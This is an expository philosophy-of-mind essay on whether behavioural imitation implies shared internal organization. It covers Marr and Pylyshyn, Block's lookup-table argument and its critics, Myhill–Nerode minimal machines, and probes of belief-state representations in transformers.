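# Does Behaving Like a Human Mean Working Like One? Imitation and Functional Organization

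## What it means for two systems to work the same way

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system does from how it does it. The distinction matters more now that language models, the programs behind chatbots, write answers that readers often cannot tell from a person's. To decide whether the models produce those answers in anything like the way a person does, we need to define "the same way", and it is better to start with machines simpler than chatbots.

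Suppose two devices add whole numbers and never make a mistake. To add 47 and 38, one works in columns. It adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The other starts at 47 and counts up by one, 38 times. Both print 85, and someone who sees only the sums can't tell which device is which.

The vision scientist Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can explain a machine. The most abstract level covers what the machine computes and why. The cash register does addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers. Addition suits a shop because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The second level covers the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, and how the numbers are written. The third covers the physical realization.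 A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the cash register, although the child uses neurons and the register uses wires and transistors. Our two adders, by contrast, share an input-output function but differ in algorithm.

The difference in algorithm can still show in the devices' speed and errors. To add two seven-digit numbers, the column device needs seven column sums, while the counting device may need millions of steps. When the correct sum is 85, the column device prints 75 if it loses a carry, and the counting device prints 84 if it misses a count. Marr used this kind of evidence in studying vision. Measurements of what people perceive persuaded him that the brain does not use his first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, though he kept his account of what the brain computes.

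In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent when they also compute it by the same algorithm on the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn calls the functional architecture. Suppose a third device adds in columns but gets each column's sum by counting, while the original column device looks it up in a built-in table of single-digit sums. "Add the columns and carry" describes both, but their procedures differ when spelled out in basic operations, so by Pylyshyn's standard they are only weakly equivalent.

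### Functional organization and its grain

A system's functional organization is the pattern of its internal states and their causal relations to one another and to its inputs and outputs, regardless of what the system is made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) specifies a functional organization by giving the number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which present states and inputs determine the next states and the outputs. The counting device has two components, a running total and the number of steps left. While steps remain, the total rises by one and the number of steps left falls by one. The column device has a component for each digit and another for the carry, and its rules are quite different.

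Any object has many functional organizations, because we can divide it into more or fewer parts and classify each part's states more or less finely. Chalmers remarks that at a coarse enough level, the brain is probably a two-component system, with one component per hemisphere. The two adders have the same organization at a coarse level, since each takes in two numbers, holds them while it works, and outputs their sum.

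Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, express Marr's levels as grains of this kind. Coarse-graining groups together all the states that are the same in some respect of interest. One map, *g*, takes each physical state to the algorithmic state it realizes, and another, *h*, takes each algorithmic state to a state at the level of input and output. Two systems in the same physical state must therefore agree at both of the coarser levels. But *g* and *h* are many-to-one, so agreement at a coarser level does not guarantee agreement at a finer one. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many machines can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realizability. This does not imply that any material will do, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against that inference.

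So sameness passes from fine to coarse for free. Anyone who reasons from good imitation to shared workings is going in the other direction.

### Three claims about a behavioural match

Two systems match in behaviour when they give the same outputs for the inputs compared, or the same distribution of outputs if chance is involved. People draw at least three different conclusions from such a match, and often don't distinguish between them.

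The boldest claim is that matching behaviour entails the same functional organization. The adders show that this is false in general. A defender has to add a condition, such as that neither system has any idle parts or that both must work within tight limits of time and memory, and the argument then depends mostly on that condition.

It is much safer to say that a match is *evidence* of shared organization. How good the evidence is depends on how likely the match would have been anyway:

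odds of shared organization after the match = odds before × P(match | shared) ÷ P(match | different)

Correct sums are equally probable whether or not two devices work the same way, because any working adder produces them, so they don't change the odds that the devices work the same way. Those odds rise considerably if two faulty devices both print 75 for 47 + 38 and are both off by ten on the same other sums. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, give similar advice to researchers who compare AI models with people. They argue that a match in a single model is at most a proof of possibility, and that it counts for more when it covers many related effects and includes the contrasts that experimenters designed to tell one theory from another.

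*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on testing such theories, makes a more sceptical argument that none of the usual evidence, including response times and verbal reports, can favour one computational model of the mind over another unless the states in the model correspond to types of brain state. If that is right, behavioural evidence about a system's algorithms must be combined with evidence from inside the system.

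The remaining claim is that a match in behaviour guarantees sameness at *some* coarse grain. This is true by definition at the coarsest grain, the input-output function itself, but we can sometimes infer more from behaviour. If the two numbers arrive one after the other, each adder must be in a state that depends on the first number while it waits for the second, or it could not go on to give the right sum. So behaviour alone is enough to establish this fact about the inside of both machines, though not what form the stored number takes or what the machine does with it. Much of the disagreement over imitation is about how fine a grain this kind of reasoning can reach.

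Weak equivalence is a relation between functions, so it covers every possible input, but an experimenter can test only some of them. A column adder with room for just three digits gives the right answer for all 250,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 499, but for 600 + 600 it prints 200. Pylyshyn notes that mathematicians sometimes try to prove that a program computes a given function, since testing reaches only a finite subset of inputs. Nobody has a proof of that kind for the function a person computes.

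Pylyshyn also describes a box that gives off electrical blips. Observers find that a double blip normally comes before a single one, but that the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the order of the blips follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The observers could easily build a model that reproduces this regularity, but they would learn next to nothing about the box from it. The regularity would disappear if the box sent German words instead.

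### How a language model is built

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recalculates every list, mixing in information from other tokens, and the last layer's numbers become the probabilities. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The numbers calculated between input and output are the model's internal activity. They depend on the text, and researchers with access to the model can record or change them. A separate set of numbers, the weights or parameters, determines how each layer calculates. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) note in *Process-Constituted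 Intelligence* that the weights typically stay fixed between releases.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model has billions of weights, which an automatic procedure tunes on large datasets. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in text written mostly by people, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. This later training can reward answers that no person would have given, so a finished chatbot is only partly an imitator. No one specifies an algorithm at any stage. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers understand the training objective well, but the behaviour of the resulting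 systems much less.

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just twenty tokens. Strong equivalence between such a model and a person also seems unlikely, because there is little reason to think that layers of arithmetic and living neurons offer the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence is neither attainable nor desirable for AI, and that weak equivalence is too low a standard. They propose a middle grade, on which two systems are alike to the extent that they share seven features of process, including trying and revising, tolerating uncertainty, and being changed by the work. Confusingly, they call this middle grade "strong" and rename Pylyshyn's "hard". They rate Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices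 in psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

An intermediate standard is reasonable to want, and researchers can apply this one to people and machines alike, but it is very coarse. Neither of the two adders tries anything, revises anything or learns from the job, so they appear to match on all seven features, even though one carries and the other counts. Agreement by this standard would show that two systems approach a task in a similar style, but would leave most of their functional organization undetermined.

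### Why it matters for questions about minds

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. An older view, analytic behaviourism, treats talk about minds as shorthand for talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Chandaria and colleagues recall that Hilary Putnam objected to behaviourism by imagining a race of "super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to show it. For a behaviourist, a complete behavioural match settles whether a system has a mind like ours, but a functionalist must first infer the system's organization from its behaviour and decide what level of detail matters. Computational functionalists think the algorithm is the right level. Others think the relevant organization includes finer physical or biological detail, in which case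 even strong equivalence would not be enough to establish that a system has a mind like ours.

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that organization is what matters for conscious experience. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon system could share your brain's organization neuron for neuron and yet experience nothing. If your neurons were then replaced one at a time with chips that did exactly what they did, your organization and behaviour would stay the same throughout, but by the end your experience would be gone. It might vanish all at once, in which case replacing a single neuron would switch off all your consciousness, and any particular point for this seems arbitrary. Or it might fade, in which case you would at some stage sincerely describe a vivid red while seeing only a tepid pink, and be wrong about every experience you had, although your reasoning was unimpaired.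 Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he rejects the supposition.

A companion argument is meant to show that the *kind* of experience stays the same too. In this thought experiment, a switch alternates between a neural circuit in your brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two gave different experiences, flipping the switch would change your experience from red to blue without your noticing.

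Chalmers says these arguments make his view plausible but do not conclusively prove it. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen resists the first argument partly by arguing that consciousness is vague, which would allow borderline cases. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) contends that the switching argument has a gap that nobody can close.

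Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to systems that share the same organization in enough detail to determine how they would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons would probably be detailed enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might be. A system could give the same answers as a person without sharing that organization. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would do this by looking up every reply in a stored list.

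## Lookup tables and the argument that imitation needs more than memory

Block designed this machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's 1950 test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, but some of his readers defined intelligence as passing it. That definition is too easy to refute, so Block fixes its flaws before arguing against it.

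A system might pass the Turing test once by luck, or fail it because of a blown fuse, so Block replaces passing with a disposition to pass. He then removes the judge, because some judges would mark down an intelligent machine for its odd style and others are gullible. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block replaces the judge's verdict with a requirement that replies be "sensible", and lets the behaviourist define that word. Finally, he replaces the disposition with a capacity, because an intelligent person can pretend to be stupid. On the repaired definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli.

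The counterexample relies on the fact that a person can type only finitely many strings of English sentences in an hour, because typing speed is limited and English has a finite number of words. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Suppose a large team records every such string, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

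The machine is a lookup table whose input is the whole conversation so far. It is intelligent by the repaired definition, since it has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

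### What Block does not claim

Block also holds that a system can think without working the way people do. He imagines Martians whose behaviour nobody can distinguish from ours, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different. One species might reason directly with the sentences of its spoken language, for example, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. Block says that denying the Martians intelligence because of such a difference would be "crude human chauvinism". So in his view some ways of producing the behaviour, such as the lookup table's, rule out intelligence, but no single way is required for it.

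Block also wants to show that he is not inventing a new meaning for "intelligent". In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Once we learn this, we stop crediting Jones with the chess, although his moves are as good as ever. The table differs from Jones in that the grandmasters see each other's moves during the game, whereas the programmers finish before the judge types a word. Block adds in a note that the programmers aren't essential. A copy of the machine that came into being by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would involve.

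One can also reply to Block that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of flaws in its conversation rather than in how it works. A table finished last year contains nothing about this morning's news, and Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), mentions critics who argue that no fixed table could suit a changing natural and social environment. If they are right, the machine never matches a person's behaviour, and the example does not refute behaviourism. Block had already answered that the programmers could model an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. This answer seems adequate, because a person who has missed the news can still think, so missing the news can't be why the machine lacks intelligence.

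Response times don't distinguish the table from a person either. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that someone who can do arithmetic will take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would be recognizable as a machine. But the programmers can store a time for each character along with the reply, so the machine pauses wherever Aunt Bertha would.

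### How big the table would be

Suppose the judge chooses among a million possible remarks at each of 60 turns. The table needs a million branches after one turn, 10¹² after two, and 10³⁶⁰ after 60. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Other assumptions also give unmanageably large numbers. Block mentions a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, for a conversation of 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities each. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), limits the speakers to a vocabulary of 850 words and twenty remarks of ten words each, but the table still requires 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. McDermott assumes an hour-long conversation with remarks of up to 500 characters and arrives at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

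Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is defining intelligence and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His reply works against the behaviourist, but it is much less relevant to anyone who treats good conversation as evidence about real machines, because a real machine cannot be a table of this kind. In the odds formula, a hypothesis that no physical device could satisfy starts with odds of zero, and no amount of matching behaviour can raise them. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, say that Turing needed only a claim about real machines. On their reading, he held that machines that do well in the test think in the actual world, not in every possible world.

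Block suggests two ways a physical version might still be possible. Matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Or the programmers might combine a smaller tree with some of ELIZA's tricks. The machine wouldn't have to be perfect to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Shieber (2007) answers the suggestion about matter by citing physicists working on quantum gravity, who have found that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. Shieber accepts that the table is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically prove intelligence. But he argues that a conversation can rule out the table with very high probability.

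He first needs to generalize from the few conversations a judge has held to the many the judge might have held. If you throw darts at random at a board and three quarters of them land on red, you can be fairly sure that more than half of the board is red, and surer the more darts you throw. We can say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge draws *k* sequences at random, the probability that a system without this capacity would respond sensibly to at least three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

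The other half of the argument concerns storage. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five per word, so the number of conversations a table must cover doubles with every character. A table with *S* bits of storage therefore runs out after about

number of words = log₂(S) ÷ 5

Shieber generously supposes that the universe can store one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 670, so a table that size could cover a conversation of about 670 bits, which is some 140 words or less than a minute of talk. Because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the storage, a universe that could hold a thousand orders of magnitude more would extend it to just 800 words or so.

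Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortens the limit by accounting for the time it takes to fetch a reply. With the whole universe as its memory, the machine could sustain a test of about 37 seconds. But in 37 seconds no signal can reach a memory more than 37 light-seconds away, and a machine of that radius could store only enough replies for a 27-second test. Repeating the calculation hardly changes this figure. Using the storage limit based on surface area lowers it to 18 seconds, and a machine one mile in radius that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

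The same formula applies to a language model. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the logarithm of that is about 44, so if it were used purely as a table, it would run out within nine words. We can therefore tell without looking inside a chatbot that it isn't retrieving whole conversations from a list. The sampling argument depends on the judge's choice of questions, though. A partial table of the most common remarks would last much longer against a judge who made small talk than against one who asked for a limerick about a tax return.

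### Adding twenty numbers

Levesque, who is also a computer scientist, considers what a system must be doing if it isn't using a table in a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a book of rules for answering messages in Chinese. His answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but he understands no Chinese, and he claims that he still wouldn't if he memorized the book. Levesque thinks that depends on the book. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, he uses a simpler task instead, adding twenty ten-digit numbers.

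One way to produce the sum is to look it up in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The reader uses the first number on the list to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until he finds the sum printed at the last level. Someone who uses Book A isn't adding, even if he has memorized it. But Book A has 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. A book with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

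Book B is a pamphlet containing a table of the hundred sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The reader starts with the rightmost column and adds its twenty digits one at a time to a running total, which never exceeds 199. He writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats this until he has done all ten columns. According to Levesque, someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of arithmetic and thinks he is shuffling meaningless marks.

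Levesque argues more generally that once there are too many answers to store, the only alternative is to break the numbers into parts, work on those and combine the results. He thinks we would call any such procedure addition, however bizarre, as long as it used no outside source of answers and extended easily to longer lists. On this view, adding twenty ten-digit numbers is already too complex to fake. Conversation in Chinese is far more complicated, and he sees no reason to think it would be easier to fake.

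This is persuasive for addition, where we know exactly which function the room has to compute. The extension to conversation is more a challenge to Searle than a demonstration, and Levesque grants that we can currently describe only vaguely what a book for Chinese would contain. His examples also show that compactness leaves much of the internal organization open. Book D works on two columns at a time, with a table of 100 × 100 sums. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. A binary version needs only a 2 × 2 table. Levesque counts all of these as adding, and they all give the same answers, but their parts differ and pass through different states.

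Multiplication is a more striking case, which Levesque also mentions. To multiply 47 by 38, most people were taught to find four products: 4 × 3, 4 × 8, 7 × 3 and 7 × 8. A method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 needs only three. It finds 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 8 = 56 and (4 + 7) × (3 + 8) = 121. Subtracting 12 and 56 from 121 leaves 53, which is the sum of 4 × 8 and 7 × 3, so the answer is 1,200 + 530 + 56 = 1,786. Both procedures fit on a page, and neither is part of the other. For a pair of thousand-digit numbers, the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, while applying the 1962 method repeatedly takes about 57,000.

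### Could the table have a mind after all?

McDermott disputes Block's verdict that the table isn't intelligent, which nearly everyone accepts. Suppose scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's psychology accurately, and we are willing to credit it with beliefs and intelligence. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its store of beliefs and replying. Compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, which means writing out several rounds of its instructions in a row. Aunt Bertha's test lasts an hour, so her loop runs a limited number of times on a limited range of remarks. A compiler with an absurd amount of space could unroll the whole loop and work out every result in advance, leaving Block's table. No step would change the program's behaviour, and McDermott finds none at which the program could plausibly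 lose its beliefs and intelligence.

He adds that a drawing of the tree doesn't show how a conversation moves from one branch to the next. A machine can record its position among 10¹⁷’⁵⁰⁰ branches in fewer than 60,000 bits. The tree would look the same whether the machine looked up the next position or reached it by the same computations on beliefs that the original program performed.

That last point is right, and it usefully warns against confusing a description of what a machine would do with a description of how it works. The unrolling argument is less convincing, because a gradual change can still be a large one. The compiler preserves the input-output function at every step. The original program has a single state for "the judge is called Pradeep", and any later reply can depend on it. In the finished table, that state has been replaced by an enormous number of separate branches, one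 for each way the conversation could have gone, with no common part connecting them. Whether or not the table keeps Aunt Bertha's mind, it has lost most of her program's functional organization, even though none of the steps changed her conversation.

*GAZP vs. GLUT* asks where the table came from, a question that most discussions of it skip. Almost all possible tables contain gibberish, so one that talks like a person needs an explanation. Perhaps someone computed it from a specification of a human brain, or searched a vast collection of tables and picked one that sounded human. In both cases Yudkowsky traces the talk back to a mind, and he compares the table to a mobile phone, which can "discuss" consciousness because there is a person at the other end. He thinks a table that arose by pure chance would not be conscious, which is close to what Block says about the intelligence of his accidental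 machine.

Yudkowsky is writing about consciousness in that essay, but his reasoning also applies to functional organization. An elaborate match with human behaviour is too improbable to be a coincidence, so a human process very likely helped produce it. That process might be inside the imitator, or it might have ended long ago. For a language model, the people who wrote the training text already supply such a process.

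### The positive argument

To bring the process inside the machine, a defender of shared organization can combine the point about history with the point about size:

1. People respond sensibly to an enormous range of inputs, including new ones, and no physical system can store all of those responses in advance.
2. So a system of realistic size that matches people across that range, without outside help, must compute its responses.
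3. The shortest way to compute human responses runs through the regularities that produce them, such as what people believe, what they want and how they reason.
4. Training finds the shortest way, or something close to it.

If all four are true, a trained system that matches people widely enough contains much of the organization behind their responses.

The claim that nobody can store all the responses is about as secure as any in this debate, but it rules out only a complete table. A system could store many fragments and combine them by simple rules, much as Block's hybrid machine would. McDermott doubts that such tricks could substantially reduce the 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branches, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to produce the program. People also reuse stock phrases, so some reliance on storage doesn't make a system different from a person.

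The step from "not stored" to "computed" holds if we add "without outside help". The condition is needed because Jones neither stores his chess moves nor works them out. An example of McDermott's shows that the step is not trivial. A judge introduces himself as Pradeep and warns that he will check later whether the machine remembers. A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name, while a program that can store and retrieve the name needs only one. The program saves space because it has an internal state that depends on the judge's name and little else, and a person in the same conversation has such a state too. Limited memory therefore pushes different systems towards some of the same internal distinctions, but only coarse ones. Two systems can both keep track of the name and have nothing else in common, just as Books B and D both carry digits.

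The claim about the shortest route is harder to assess. One argument for it is that a person's next sentence depends on what they know and what they are trying to do, so a predictor that represents those things can replace a huge list of separate facts about word order with a few general ones. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) describes text as the shadow of the writer's thoughts, and says that a language model's task is to model those thoughts in order to predict the text. Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that text contains enough information for this, since language is imprecise and writers make mistakes. The doubt is reasonable, because different trains of thought can end in the same sentence.

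Yudkowsky's main point counts against the premise. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list chose 53 and 61 and multiplied them to get 3,233, which is easy. A predictor gets 3,233 first and has to find the 53, which means factoring, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. The best way to predict the page is therefore a different and harder algorithm than the one that produced it. Similarly, a writer can copy a figure from a calculator, but a predictor has to get it some other way. A predictor also has to work out which of countless possible people wrote the text, which the writer doesn't need to do. Yudkowsky infers that prediction is a harder task than being a person, and that it would be surprising if the systems trained on it ended up thinking as people do.

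That inference from the task to the systems is somewhat hasty. Perfect prediction of human text would require abilities that no person has, but actual models predict imperfectly, and the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence of how they do it. The need for such abilities also doesn't show that prediction is harder in every respect than what a human mind does, since people do many things besides write. The example of the primes does establish the narrower claim that predicting a process well and running it can require different algorithms, which is enough for the present argument.

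Appealing to brevity has a further problem. Block describes several machines that avoid the explosive growth of his table, including one that computes the path of every particle in your body and one that simulates your neurons. These would reproduce your replies by going through the processes that cause them, but they would do far more computation than the replies require. A shorter program would leave out every detail of particles and neurons that made no difference to what you said. So if the shortest program does rely on human regularities, they are probably coarse ones, of the kind that we share with the Martians.

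Finally, training may not find the shortest program. No general procedure can do so for arbitrary data, and the usual training of a language model isn't designed to. It favors anything that lowers the prediction error, including memorized passages and shortcuts, which are rules that rely on a cue that works in familiar cases but fails in others. The training text is too large to memorize whole, so general rules still have an advantage, which gives the premise some support. But the general rule that is easiest to reach by small adjustments to the weights may not be the shortest one.

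A program's speed matters as well as its length. The counting adder is easier to describe than the column adder, but far slower on large numbers. A language model has a fixed number of layers to calculate each token, so it cannot use a short program that needs more steps than those layers allow unless it spreads the work over many tokens. The limits that rule out a lookup table for a machine can therefore also rule out the shortest program. A brain works under different limits, since its neurons are slow but a great many are active at once.

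## Theorems on how far behaviour fixes internal structure

The argument from size shows that a compact imitator must compute its replies, but not how much of that computation it must share with a person. Mathematicians have answered this question exactly for simple machines, and newer theorems extend the answer to systems that predict, pursue goals or recognize images. Each theorem depends on precise conditions, so we can ask whether people and language models meet them.

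### Machines with no spare states

Three internal states are enough for a device that receives a stream of 0s and 1s and keeps a lamp lit whenever the number of 1s so far is divisible by 3. The states, 0, 1 and 2, correspond to the possible remainders when that number is divided by 3. Each 1 moves the device from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 back to 0, while a 0 leaves the state unchanged. The lamp is on in state 0.

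Two states would not be enough. If one copy of the device receives the input 1 and another receives 11, both lamps are off. If each copy then receives a further 11, the first has received three 1s, so its lamp must light, but the second has received four, so its lamp must stay off. Copies in the same state would have responded identically, so the device needs two "off" states, one for the history 1 and another for 11, besides its "on" state. It doesn't need to distinguish 111 from no input at all, because the correct lamp setting is the same in both cases, whatever input follows.

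The logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this reasoning into a theorem in the late 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same result after either of them. The smallest machine that produces a given behaviour has one state for each class of equivalent histories, and any two machines of that size with that behaviour differ only in the names of their states. Edward Moore had proved a similar result in 1956 for machines that give an output in every state.

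Larger machines can have the same behaviour and the same number of states but different organizations. Suppose a second device tracks the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 9, and lights its lamp when the remainder is 0, 3 or 6. Its lamp behaves exactly like the first device's, although it has separate states for three 1s and six. A third device also has nine states, but it tracks the remainders when the number of 1s and the number of 0s are each divided by 3, and it ignores the 0s when it sets the lamp. A run of 1s takes the second device through all nine of its states and the third through only three.

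They do share a coarser organization. If we group the second device's states as {0, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 8}, the groups follow the same rules as the three states of the small device, and a similar grouping works for the third. The reachable states of any deterministic machine can be grouped in this way to match the states of the minimal machine with the same behaviour. So we can infer a deterministic machine's organization from its behaviour down to the level of the minimal machine's states, but no finer.

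This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, since it also covers Block's lookup table, whose branches we could sort into groups in the same way. A minimal machine has a single state for each of these groups. Even two minimal machines can have different parts. One three-state machine could be a wheel with three positions, and another could be a pair of switches with one combination unused. These have different functional organizations on Chalmers's definition, which counts components.

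We can infer more about a system's internal structure when it must produce outputs along the way. Suppose an adder receives two numbers one column at a time, starting from the right, and must print each digit of the sum before it sees the next column. The smallest such adder has exactly two states, one for a carry and one for no carry. The counting adder had no carry only because we let it wait until it had received both numbers in full.

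Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a sealed machine if nobody knows how many states it has, because a larger machine could pass the same tests and then behave differently. If the machine is known to have at most *n* states, input sequences shorter than 2*n* are enough to distinguish it from any other machine with at most *n* states that behaves differently. This is practical for a device as simple as a lamp, but a memory of just 100 bits has about 10³⁰ states, so the guarantee doesn't help someone testing a chatbot.

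Training doesn't reliably produce minimal machines either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applies Myhill and Nerode's idea to networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Different sequences can lead to the same position, and they then allow the same continuations. A network trained on artificially generated games treated such sequences alike 98% of the time. One trained on championship games almost never did, although about 65% of the distinctions it drew between different positions were correct.

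### Predicting a source and being one

A language model outputs probabilities, so we need to define equivalence in terms of them. Two histories belong to the same *predictive state* if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. A perfect predictor must distinguish histories in different predictive states, or it will eventually give a wrong probability.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats a pattern of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The source has three hidden states, one for each place in the pattern. An observer who joins partway through and sees 01 knows that the next digit is the random one, while an observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was random or fixed. Both should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after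 that is certain to be 0 following 01, and has only a 25% chance of being 0 following 10. The predictor therefore needs to distinguish 01 from 10, even though its prediction for the next digit should be the same after both.

The predictor has to track a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each of the source's hidden states. When a digit arrives, the predictor multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce that digit, moves the result to the state that follows, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The source is always in one of three states, but a predictor that starts with no information can pass through seven belief states, and in only three of them is it certain which state the source is in.

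Predicting a source is therefore a different task from being one, and the predictor often needs more states. Shai and colleagues add that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequences, so even a perfect record of the output doesn't identify the source. To predict what an angry writer will write, a model must register that the writer is probably angry, but it doesn't need a state that works as anger does in a person. The contrast is less sharp when the model writes the text itself. Its estimate that the writer is angry makes angry words more likely, and those words then raise the estimate. The estimate thus has one of the causal roles of anger, though not necessarily any others.

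The same researchers tested whether trained networks track belief states. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next token. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activity, to recover the correct beliefs from the 64 numbers that the transformer held for each token. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually as the transformer trained. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

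Another source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-digit prediction, so a network that kept only that prediction would merge them. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The probe recovered the beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer.

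These experiments are good, and they support the theory's predictions about information. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that the networks use the beliefs the probe found. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-random-digits task perfectly, even though its beliefs don't have the simple linear layout the probe looks for. Perfect prediction therefore requires the network to contain the information, but not in any particular format.

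Accurate prediction doesn't require a particular algorithm either. The exact method updates beliefs one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, processes all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference. The attention mechanism starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The corrections shrink with distance by a fixed factor, such as 0.55 per token. The resulting sums form a different fractal from the correct beliefs, and the next part of the layer converts them into something close to the beliefs that the exact method produces.

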